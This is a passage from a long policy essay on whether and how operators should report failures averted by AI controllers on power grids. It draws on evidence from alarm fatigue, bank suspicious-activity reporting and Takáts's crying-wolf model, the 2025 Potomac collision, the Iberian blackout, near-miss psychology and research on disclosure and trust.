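The power industry did worst on two of the three measures, and its peak was higher than the rate at Milford Haven. These figures are 15 years old, and some companies have since reduced their number of alarms. Targets also vary. *Alarm management by numbers*, from Emerson, another equipment maker, gives a typical target of 288 alarms a day per person, twice the EEMUA figure.

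Suppose the power company's controller makes 4,000 minor corrections a year in addition to averting 40 overloads. A message for each would average 11 a day, or 8% of EEMUA's 144. The staff could cope with that average, but the messages would cluster on hot evenings, when the staff are busiest. Few of the messages would also qualify as alarms. In the definitions that IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* takes from the two documents, an alarm indicates a problem that requires someone to act. If the controller has already dealt with the problem and the staff have nothing to do, the message belongs in a log or on a display. The averted blackout does qualify, because the staff could postpone maintenance on the second line.

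### What happened when hospitals cut their alarms

Hospitals have measured alarm fatigue more thoroughly than industry has. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most only appeared on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. The researchers checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 89% were false.

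Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, although a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also just be busier.

It is often easy to remove most of the alarms that need no response. Görges and colleagues (2009) studied an intensive care unit and calculated that waiting 19 seconds before sounding an alarm would eliminate about two thirds of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to nothing, because the reading would have returned to normal by then. Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the alarm settings on a heart ward in Boston so that every remaining audible alarm required a nurse to respond. Audible alarms fell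 by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the researchers found no patients harmed by the change. But they studied only one ward, before and after the change, and missed emergencies are rare enough that one ward could easily go months without any.

A later randomised trial was less encouraging. Bonafide and colleagues (2018) had staff on four hospital units discuss the patients with the most alarms at a daily meeting, and compared those units with four others. Alarms fell for the patients discussed, but not measurably for the units as a whole. Changing the rule that produces the alarms therefore seems to work better than asking busy staff to reduce them case by case. A reporting duty likewise needs a good rule, from the start, for what triggers a report.

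### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) asked whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for factors such as tornado strength. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

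Later surveys only partly support the explanation that people stop listening after false alarms. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, but also that their beliefs about the false-alarm rate had little to do with the actual rate. If people don't know how often warnings are wrong, it is unclear how false alarms could discourage them from taking shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. People who *believed* that more warnings were false said they were more likely to act. These results make the explanation less certain, but they don't refute Simmons and Sutter's study, which counted deaths, while surveys rely on what people remember or say they would do.

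For the city with the weak power line, this evidence applies mostly to warnings. If the operator told hospitals to test their generators every time the controller rerouted power, some would eventually stop testing them. A yearly count of averted blackouts doesn't require residents to act immediately, so it can't reduce their willingness to respond the way repeated warnings can.

### Banks that report too much

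Regulators can receive far more reports than they can follow up, even though they don't have to act within seconds. Banks in the United States must file a *suspicious activity report* when they suspect a crime, and a separate report on any cash transaction over $10,000. In the 2024 fiscal year, financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million cash transaction reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives them, counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports the next year, according to *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure. That is about 15 times as many reports as Pennsylvania's hospitals file.

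Rusch (2025) notes in *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* that authorities have fined many banks for filing late or failing to file. A bank that reports an innocent customer, however, usually pays nothing. Lawyers call the resulting over-reporting *defensive filing*. In Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, an investigator at the US tax agency complains that "if everything is important, then nothing is important". The investigator's teams have to sort through thousands of reports a month in large districts.

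The Treasury set the threshold for cash reports in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. Congress's audit office, the GAO, calculated that the adjusted threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) adds that law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports in FinCEN's search portal from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also search copies in their own systems, so the share of reports used is probably higher.

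Reporting a problem can also become a substitute for solving it. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* argues that banks would report a suspicious customer, keep the account open and report again about every 90 days, with the reports serving as a "regulatory shield". A power company could likewise report the same overloaded line every quarter for five years without fixing it, then point to the reports when the city lost power.

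The US government is trying to reduce the number of reports. Guidance issued in October 2025 aimed to cut unnecessary filings (PYMNTS's *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings* (2025)). In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report and might take into account how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)).

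Europe has had similar trouble with reports of personal data breaches. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must tell the authorities about a breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A few months after the law took effect in 2018, a deputy head of the British data regulator said that its phone line was getting about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they had nothing to report. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, up from 363 a year earlier. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to require a notice only when a breach is likely to pose a *high* risk, and to give companies 96 hours to send it.

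### Takáts's model of crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts worked out why penalties for silence can make reports useless. In the model of Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf*, a bank checks transfers and reports some of them, and the government decides how hard to investigate each one. If the government proves that a transfer was money laundering and the bank hadn't reported it, the bank pays a fine. The model depends on five assumptions:

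- A report is coarse. It marks a transfer as suspicious but can't convey everything the bank knows.
- The bank pays only for missed cases, never for false reports.
- The bank is never certain whether a transfer is innocent.
- The bank has to spend money checking every transfer to find the suspicious ones.
- Nobody can reconstruct afterwards how suspicious a transfer looked to the bank at the time.

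The paper uses algebra, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's check flags 90% of those and 10% of the 900 innocent ones. The check then flags 180 transfers, half of them laundering, and leaves 820 unflagged, of which 10 (1 in 82) are laundering.

If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, the government knows which transfers to focus on. In the model, the optimal effort for the government to spend on a transfer is proportional to the chance that the transfer is laundering. If it discovers the truth about half of the reported transfers and 1 in 82 of the others, it uncovers about 45 of the 100 laundering cases.

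If the bank doesn't report an unflagged transfer, it has a 1 in 6,724 chance of being fined, because the chance that the transfer is laundering is 1/82 and the chance that the government would find out is also 1/82. If a report costs $100 to write, silence is cheaper as long as the fine is below 6,724 × $100, or about $672,000. Above that, the bank saves money by reporting all 1,000 transfers.

Once it does, a reported transfer has a 10% chance of being laundering, the same chance the government would have assumed without any reports. Although the higher fine has produced more than five times as many reports, the government's best option is now to investigate every transfer lightly, and it uncovers 10 cases instead of 45. If it kept spending as much as before, it would still uncover only about 21, because investigating any one transfer more thoroughly gets increasingly expensive in the model.

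Fines can also be too low. If checking a transfer costs $10, the bank won't bother unless the fine is at least about $25,500. A fine between the two limits works as intended. The upper limit falls when reports become cheaper, which matters especially if an AI writes them. If a report costs $1 instead of $100 and checking still costs $10, no fine works, because the bank needs a fine of about $9,300 to make it check, but anything over $6,700 makes it report everything. Takáts foresaw that technology would cause this problem and proposed charging banks a fee for each report, since each one makes all the others slightly less informative. He also concluded that fines should go down as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder anyway, which raises the bank's risk of getting caught.

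Two of the assumptions are weaker for power companies. An operator can attach a score for how close the grid came to a blackout, so its report need not be coarse, and an inspector can later check that score against the switching log. A regulator with reliable scores could sort reports by them, so extra reports would do little harm.

### Do banks really cry wolf?

The American record up to 2004 fits the model. Takáts cites estimates that fines rose sixfold from 1996 to 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But a handful of yearly national figures could have other explanations, such as prosecutors turning to terrorism after September 2001. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) explain high report volumes differently.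 They find more reports in counties where banks face stronger competition and lower profits, and argue that such banks relax their policies and attract criminal customers, which creates more suspicious activity to report.

Better data comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013. Authorities inspected 325 of them, and the study compared each inspected bank, before and after its inspection, with similar uninspected banks. Reports rose by about 18%, and almost all of the increase followed inspections that led to some disciplinary action. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which rates every report for risk, gave high ratings to about the same share of reports as before, which suggests that the extra reports were not mostly worthless.

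Italian banks also rate the risk of their own reports. After an inspection, the share they marked as high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, but the authority's ratings did not change significantly. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they had found riskier cases, or may have wanted to look diligent. In either case, a score that a power company attaches to its own report helps only if someone else can check it.

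dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reach a gloomier conclusion about the same country. They studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to use their own judgement instead of fixed criteria, and found that false reports had probably increased. They also concluded that missed cases had fallen, though they inferred this from a model because nobody can count the laundering that went unnoticed.

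The two Italian studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because one measures what an inspection adds to a bank's reports and the other measures the effect of a new rule on the whole system. In Takáts's model, too, pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that enforcement always produces useless reports, but a power regulator can't use it to work out where the limit lies.

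### A hundred operators and one regulator

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 operators, each with the 40 serious and 4,000 minor corrections a year described above. If they report everything, the regulator gets 404,000 reports, of which 1% are serious. A reviewer who spends about three quarters of an hour on each can read 2,200 a year, so the regulator would need 184 reviewers.

A filter could pass on 95% of the serious events and 2% of the minor ones:

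| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Minor reports | 400,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 404,000 | 11,800 |
| Share that are serious | 1% | 32% |
| Reviewers needed | 184 | 6 |

The filter loses 200 serious events a year, but the regulator would miss far more without it. No regulator is likely to hire the 184 people needed to read every report. Six reviewers who picked unfiltered reports at random would read 13,200 and find about 130 serious ones, missing nearly 3,900.

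The estimate of six reviewers assumes that reports arrive evenly through the year, but extreme weather could bring many at once. If a tenth of the year's filtered reports arrived during one week of extreme heat, the reviewers would receive 1,180 reports that week and could read only about 300. They would still be catching up a month later. Giving operators a few weeks to file most reports would spread out the writing but not the reading, so the regulator would also have to sort the queue by how serious each event was. Requiring duplicate forms for several agencies, as in cybersecurity, would lengthen the queue without adding information.

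### Reports to act on and records to count

The 400,000 minor corrections are useless as individual messages, but a regulator can count them without reading them, and their total for each line and each month could reveal a network in decline. This total has to come from the unfiltered records, because the number of reports that pass the filter can mislead. An ordinary operator in the example has 118 such reports a year, 38 serious and 80 minor. If its serious events double, the number rises by 32%, to 156. If only its minor corrections double, it rises by 68%, to 198. A regulator who watched only this number would worry more about an operator whose minor corrections had doubled than about one whose serious events had.

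Italian banks report suspicious transactions one by one and separately send monthly anonymous totals of all large transactions, grouped by type, branch and the customer's line of business. In 2012 and 2013, they filed about 113,000 individual reports for the authorities to look at. The monthly returns contained 196 million entries, according to Gara and colleagues, and nobody was supposed to read them one at a time.

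American investigators use bank reports mainly as a searchable archive. In the 2025 fiscal year, only 11.7% of the IRS's criminal cases began with a bank report, but nearly 89% had a report connected to the suspect, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. The agency searched the reports 3.9 million times (IRS, 2026). So a report that nobody reads on arrival may still help years later. But the 89% probably overstates the benefit, because banks file some 25 million reports a year, and many people who handle a lot of money will be connected to one whether or not it helped solve the case.

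This weakens the objection that unread reports are wasted, at least for records that a computer can search, but it doesn't justify sending them as notifications. An operator could keep the same data in a standard format for the regulator to search, so no one would have to open 404,000 messages. In its petition, the US nuclear industry similarly objected to the immediate notices but not to the written reports.

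### Letting software read the reports

A current language model could read all 404,000 reports without getting tired, so volume may matter less than it does for human readers. Automated sorting has reduced work elsewhere. Google said in 2023 that its software had cut the number of alerts at the bank HSBC by more than 60% while finding two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity. Google was describing its own product, however, and its figures don't show how much money laundering both the old and the new system missed.

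The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of their X-rays by two radiologists or to a system in which an AI first scored each image. Low-scoring images then went to one radiologist instead of two. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Cancers that appeared between screenings, the best measure of what a screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it).

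Two features of that trial would be hard to copy. A person still looked at every image, so the AI never dismissed a case alone. And a missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a couple of years, which let the researchers check the AI's mistakes. If software dismisses the report of a near-blackout, the power may stay on for years, and the regulator gets no sign that it missed anything.

Software that writes reports may also use up the time saved by software that reads them. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in suspicious activity reports because they make each one so easy to produce. Even a perfect filter would leave reports of 4,000 serious events a year, and once those are read, an engineer still has to decide what to do about each weak line.

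The larger concern is that a machine would again decide, unobserved, that a person needn't know. If the regulator's software marks the report on the hot evening as minor, nobody at the regulator hears of the averted blackout either. The two machines could easily make the same mistake. If the controller has the wrong limit for a line, it may record a margin of 20% when the real margin was 2%, and software that sorts reports by the recorded margin will discard a report that an engineer should see. Like the operator's own checks, the filter needs some data that doesn't come from the controller.

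The discarded reports are hard to check because so few of them are serious. In the example, the filter rejects 392,200 reports a year, of which 200, or about 1 in 2,000, are serious. The six reviewers have time for about 1,400 extra reports. If they read a random sample of the rejects, they would expect to find 0.7 serious events, and about half the time they would find none. If the filter missed twice as many serious events, they would expect to find 1.4, and they could hardly detect the change from a single year's sample. They would learn more by reading reports that the filter only narrowly rejected, and by testing the filter on old events that engineers have already judged to be serious.

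## Whether reports of near misses change what regulators and the public do

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a passenger jet coming in to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path that crossed beneath the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

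The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists what several organisations' databases contained before the collision about how close aircraft came to each other there. The FAA regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control. It pools safety data with airlines and others through a programme called ASIAS.

| Data | Encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
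|---|---|---|
| Radar data, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet and 200 feet of height | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar flight paths, January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet | FAA |
| Pilots' voluntary reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls, among 16,116 reports | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls, among 172,518 reports | FAA, ASIAS |
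| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | None | Army |

The figure of 15,214 overstates the danger. It amounts to 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights in that period, and it includes encounters in which the helicopter's pilot could see the aeroplane and was keeping clear of it, as the rules allowed. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are harder to dismiss. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in March 2025 that the FAA could have used the data "any time", according to FlightGlobal.

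Collision-avoidance orders to pilots are a common measure of danger, but the system on the airline's jets gives none below 900 feet. The airport's count therefore left out the final stretch of the approach, where the collision happened. By that count, the airport looked safer than average. Pilots there received 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally, which put the airport 114th out of 257. The system's milder warnings continue at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport didn't record them.

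### Why nobody moved the route

FAA software selected 874 encounters around Reagan National Airport (DCA) for human review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls in the same period. The reviews focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, according to Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), but a legal flight could still be dangerous.

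The airline and the Army knew less. The airline could see pooled data only after three to six months and had no access to the radar measurements. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS and didn't analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety, so it was unaware how often they flew too high. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights over 13 months had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

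Controllers in the airport's tower did recognise the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting little explanation of why their superiors had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because the "hotspots" category was for aircraft moving on the ground.

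The controllers had singled out this location before the crash, so the FAA cannot fairly defend itself by pointing out that warnings are easy to find in a database afterwards and that it would have found alarming clusters at many of the 257 airports it had to watch. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review its data and to act on recommendations. The FAA would have learned little from a new duty to report, though the duty might have helped the Army and the airline.

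Even after 67 people died, the FAA made only some of the changes the NTSB wanted. It removed the dangerous section of the route within seven weeks. The NTSB also wanted it to define a "close proximity encounter", publish a database of these encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved in one. In September, Ryan (2026, *NTSB*) reported that the board had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable. By then the FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in four other cities and was reviewing six more. In November, the National Academies called for stronger safety oversight at the airport (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

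### High voltage in Spain

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, which summarises the findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The blackout was Europe's first from excessive voltage. When voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to protect themselves. Many of them had also been holding the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused others to disconnect. Spain's grid separated from the French and Moroccan grids 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation.

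The panel found several causes. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected. Renewable plants didn't respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants helped control it less than the rules required. Staff had to manually switch on the equipment that lowers voltage, and they didn't have time to connect all of it. According to the panel's briefing, the first significant voltage swings came at 10:30 that morning, two hours before the collapse.

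Other sources describe earlier signs. Claims Journal (2025) reported that on 22 April, excessive voltage triggered disconnections that protected railway substations but stranded at least ten high-speed trains near Madrid. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes recorded conversations in which technicians at the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and at energy companies discussed instability from January 2025 onwards. Slides by EPRI (2025) show how many hours of high voltage occurred each year and how many power plants disconnected because of it. These figures apparently come from a talk a Red Eléctrica engineer gave in 2023. According to the slides, Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability.

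So the grid operator had the data, knew about the problem and was preparing a remedy, but that doesn't prove it ignored a clear warning. Technicians probably discuss unstable voltage in many years without a blackout, and nobody has published those conversations for comparison. The counts of disconnected plants are better evidence, because a regulator could have followed them from year to year. The panel recommended better monitoring and more data exchange, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

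### Two warnings that led to action

That October, Red Eléctrica told the Spanish regulator, CNMC, that it had seen abrupt voltage variations over the previous two weeks. Brussels Signal's *Spain at urgent risk of new blackout grid operator warns* (2025) reported that these could have caused automatic disconnections and another large blackout. Spain in English (2025) noted that the voltage had stayed within its limits throughout, so Red Eléctrica was reporting a precursor that had harmed nobody. Later that month the regulator approved temporary changes to the grid's operating procedures.

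The regulator acted within weeks, but the whole country had lost power six months earlier. If the same message had arrived in March 2025, before the blackout, it might have had to wait. Red Eléctrica had also asked for specific changes, so the regulator didn't have to work out a remedy from voltage data.

The investigation in Washington also found a smaller change that did not depend on a disaster. Helicopters often set off collision warnings in airliners without the helicopter pilots knowing. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had set off warnings, it changed its procedures to make such events less likely. Homendy gives no figures on whether the change worked. The operator could make this change without anyone's permission, whereas the tower's controllers needed approval from higher up to move a route.

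### Lucky escapes can be reassuring

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to direct a simulated Mars rover and choose between driving on, at the risk of damage in a dust storm, and stopping to protect it. Some participants learned that the rover had already come through storms unharmed, and they were more willing to drive on than the others. They understood the stated odds of damage, which were the same for everyone, but felt less in danger.

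Luck also protects the reputations of people who make bad decisions. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe an experiment in which students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a manager who skipped safety checks before launching a spacecraft. In one version the spacecraft completed its mission without trouble, in another it survived a fault only because of where the sun happened to be, and in a third the same fault destroyed it. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission.

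Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. Their experiments covered evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took fewer precautions the next time if the near miss was described as a disaster that did not happen. The effect reversed when the description made clear that disaster had almost happened, for example by mentioning damage close by.

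Most of the follow-up studies come from the same research group, and an independent test was less clear-cut. *Heuristics and Biases in Cyber Security Dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013) found that recalling a near miss made people choose safer options when the choice was framed as a gain. In the second experiment, people chose more safely after a near miss than after a false alarm, but less safely than after an actual loss of data. A near miss can therefore make people more cautious, so the rover result is not universal.

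Data from US airlines between 1990 and 2007 supports the distinction between the two kinds of description. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, found that airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. This is a statistical association, and airlines may differ in how well they record the less obvious events.

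In an obvious near miss at San Francisco in July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 60 feet before it climbed away. Nobody was hurt, but the FAA stopped allowing visual approaches there at night when the neighbouring runway was closed, the situation that had confused the crew.

### What to tell people about the hot evening

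When an AI system silently averts a failure, there are no frightened witnesses or photographs, so the public's reaction depends almost entirely on how the notice is worded. An operator's public relations department might write, "Our AI system prevented a power cut last night. No customer was affected." This could be entirely true, but the experiments suggest that it would reassure readers.

The controller worked, so some reassurance is reasonable. But one success is very weak evidence about its miss rate, and stronger evidence about how often the city is in danger. Suppose a resident thinks the controller is equally likely to miss one overload in 20 or one in 200, and the network is equally likely to have 5 overloads a year or 40. The resident knows the operator announces every overload, and hears of one in the first week.

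The worse controller has a 95% chance of averting an overload and the better one 99.5%, so one success raises the resident's confidence that the controller is the better one only from 50% to 51%. However, the chance of at least one overload in a week is about 9% if there are 5 a year and 54% if there are 40, so the resident should now be about 85% sure that there are 40 a year. Multiplying the expected number of overloads by the expected miss rate gives 0.62 blackouts a year before the notice and 0.94 after it, so the resident should be more worried about the power supply even though the notice is good news about the controller.

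The operator could instead write that the city almost lost power. On the ordinary hot evening that would be false, because the battery and the emergency disconnection scheme were both available. A stronger warning would be fair if the battery were out for maintenance. Alarming descriptions made people more careful in the experiments, but they would do so even if the alarm were unjustified. An operator has a reason to exaggerate the event if it wants customers to pay for a new line, and to play it down if it wants to postpone the expense.

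A regulator could prevent both by prescribing what the notice says. An honest notice might read: "The line was about to exceed its limit. The AI controller diverted the load. If it had failed, two other safeguards were available. The line is still too small, and we plan to replace it in 2029." Neither group of experiments tested such a notice, so an operator should try it on a sample of residents and check what they conclude.

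### Does successful prevention undermine itself?

Precautions can work so well that the public decides they were unnecessary, which is often called the *preparedness paradox*. The usual example is the Year 2000 bug. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. But some countries that had spent far less also had few problems. The episode is therefore weak evidence for either successful prevention or overspending, since it is consistent with both.

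*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the paper's estimate, each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Politicians therefore have little electoral reason to fund preparedness.

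Concern also fades when nothing happens. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) found that purchases of US flood insurance jumped the year after a flood, then gradually returned to their old level. *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* (Oster, 2018) found that a large local outbreak of whooping cough reduced the share of unvaccinated children starting school by 28%.

The claim that successful prevention erodes support is plausible, but it rests mainly on anecdotes, and none of these studies shows it. Insurance doesn't prevent floods, and a quiet decade reduces concern whether it resulted from engineering or luck. Voters who fail to reward preparedness may never have supported it. There are also large exceptions, such as measles vaccination. In most rich countries, about 90% of children or more still get the vaccine decades after the disease became rare, though school rules and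 free clinics help.

Gallagher found that people in places that had not flooded, but that shared a television market with places that had, also bought more insurance, at about a third of the rate in the flooded communities. This suggests that news alone can change what people do, but the news was of actual floods, and reports of averted emergencies may not have the same effect.

Reports could even weaken support for the most important spending. Someone who reads that the controller prevented 40 overloads last year may reasonably ask why the city needs a bigger line. An operator that wants the line would have to publish the trend in these overloads and state how many more megawatts the controller can divert.

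### Disclosure and trust

Operators worry that announcing a near-blackout would make the public trust them less. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 students how 45 invented news items about a nearby nuclear plant would affect their trust in its management. Bad news reduced trust far more than good news increased it. The only favourable item with a strong effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and could legally shut it down. This suggests that giving somebody else power over the operator persuades people more than a promise of openness.

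People view disclosure more favorably when they compare it with concealment. In *Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors* by Mazor and colleagues (2004), 958 patients given invented cases expressed more trust in a doctor who fully disclosed an error than in one who did not. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that readers considered a company more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when someone else did. Participants in both studies knew about the problem whether or not the doctor or company disclosed it.

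That comparison overstates the benefit of disclosing silently averted failures. If the operator on the hot evening says nothing, residents will probably never find out, so their trust doesn't fall. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) tested openness in the Netherlands and South Korea when there was no scandal to reveal. Openness had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it. An operator concerned only with its reputation would therefore often do better to stay silent, unless it expects a leak or a later blackout to expose the averted failures.

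Requiring every operator to report removes part of this problem, because no company attracts suspicion for being the only one to report. The requirement may not raise trust, and sometimes trust should fall. If a controller prevents an emergency on the same line every week and the operator has no plan to replace the line, residents who read the report are right to trust the operator less.

### What people outside the control room can do with a report

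The NTSB's analysis of the Washington collision uses a standard description of situational awareness with three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The analysis applies these levels to the controller on duty, but they also fit the regulator. The FAA's computers had recorded thousands of encounters, so the agency had the data to perceive the danger. Its reviewers didn't recognise what the encounters meant, and its managers didn't act on the tower's projection of where they would lead.

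Scored reports can show a regulator how serious the hot evening was, and a long enough series of them can show when the controller will no longer have enough margin to avert an emergency. Regulators would build up this awareness over months, so it would not help during an emergency like Spain's, where the collapse took seconds and only automatic equipment or the staff on duty could have intervened.

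Reports also don't give readers the authority or money to act on them. A regulator that can't order an operator to strengthen a power line may fully understand the danger and still be unable to act until there is a blackout. Residents have even less direct power, though they can pressure the people who decide.

Lawmakers could at least make it harder for a regulator to leave a warning unanswered. When the NTSB sends the US transport department a safety recommendation, the department has 90 days to respond and must give its reasons if it refuses. The tower's controllers had no right to a response. A similar rule for power networks could require the regulator to respond whenever reports show that a line is getting worse, and to publish its decision once publication is safe. A response doesn't guarantee a repair, as the FAA's 11 unacceptable responses show, but it does identify who decided to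 leave the danger in place.

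## Getting honest reports: penalties, confidentiality and publicity

A regulator can respond only to the warnings it receives. After the hot evening, nobody outside the company knows that the controller averted a blackout, and the company has reasons both to keep quiet and to boast.

An operator's reasons to keep quiet mostly concern what other people could do with the report. If the city lost power the following summer, someone suing the operator could use the report to prove it knew the line was too small. The regulator might order a bigger line before the operator had planned to pay for one. Customers might lose confidence, and an attacker would learn from a leaked report where the network is weakest. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed research on reporting and found that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty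 and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting.

### Outages that utilities advertise

An averted blackout is also good advertising, especially for a utility that has spent a lot on automation. According to the trade magazine T&D World, Duke Energy Florida's self-healing lines helped customers avoid more than 280,000 extended outages in 2025. EC&M's *Duke Energy Florida Implements Self-Healing Power Grid Technology* repeats the company's figures of over 950,000 such outages and nearly 6.3 million hours of lost power avoided since January 2024, a period with three major storms. In California, PG&E spent $194 million to automate about 30% of its circuits. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* cites a government-sponsored study that credited this with avoiding 391 million minutes of customer outages, worth $828.8 million.

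Many of these customers probably lost power for a moment, so not all of the failures were averted without customers noticing, but the claims are similar because they rest on estimates of how long outages would have lasted. Duke's figures work out at 6.6 hours per avoided outage, which is plausible after a hurricane but long for an ordinary fault. The Californian study valued each avoided minute at $2.12. If repair crews would have restored power in half the time it assumed, the benefit would be half as large.

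These figures also don't include how many faults occurred or how often the automation failed. When faults at the invented utility that neglected its tree trimming doubled from 50 to 100 a year, the number of extended customer outages that its switches prevented also doubled, from 75,000 to 150,000. The utility could have advertised a record number of prevented outages while its network was getting worse.

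A record compiled from operators' announcements of averted failures will be biased, because operators have little reason to announce misses or narrow margins. A rule could correct this without banning publicity by requiring any operator that advertises its averted failures to publish the demands, misses and controller settings for the same period, and to keep publishing them in bad years.

### When it pays to report

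Economists have studied when companies will report their own violations. In the model of Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a violator compares the penalty for reporting with the expected penalty for staying silent. Let *s* be the penalty if the authorities discover an unreported violation, *p* the probability that they do, and *r* the penalty for someone who reports it first. A company that cares only about its average costs will report if

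r ≤ p × s.

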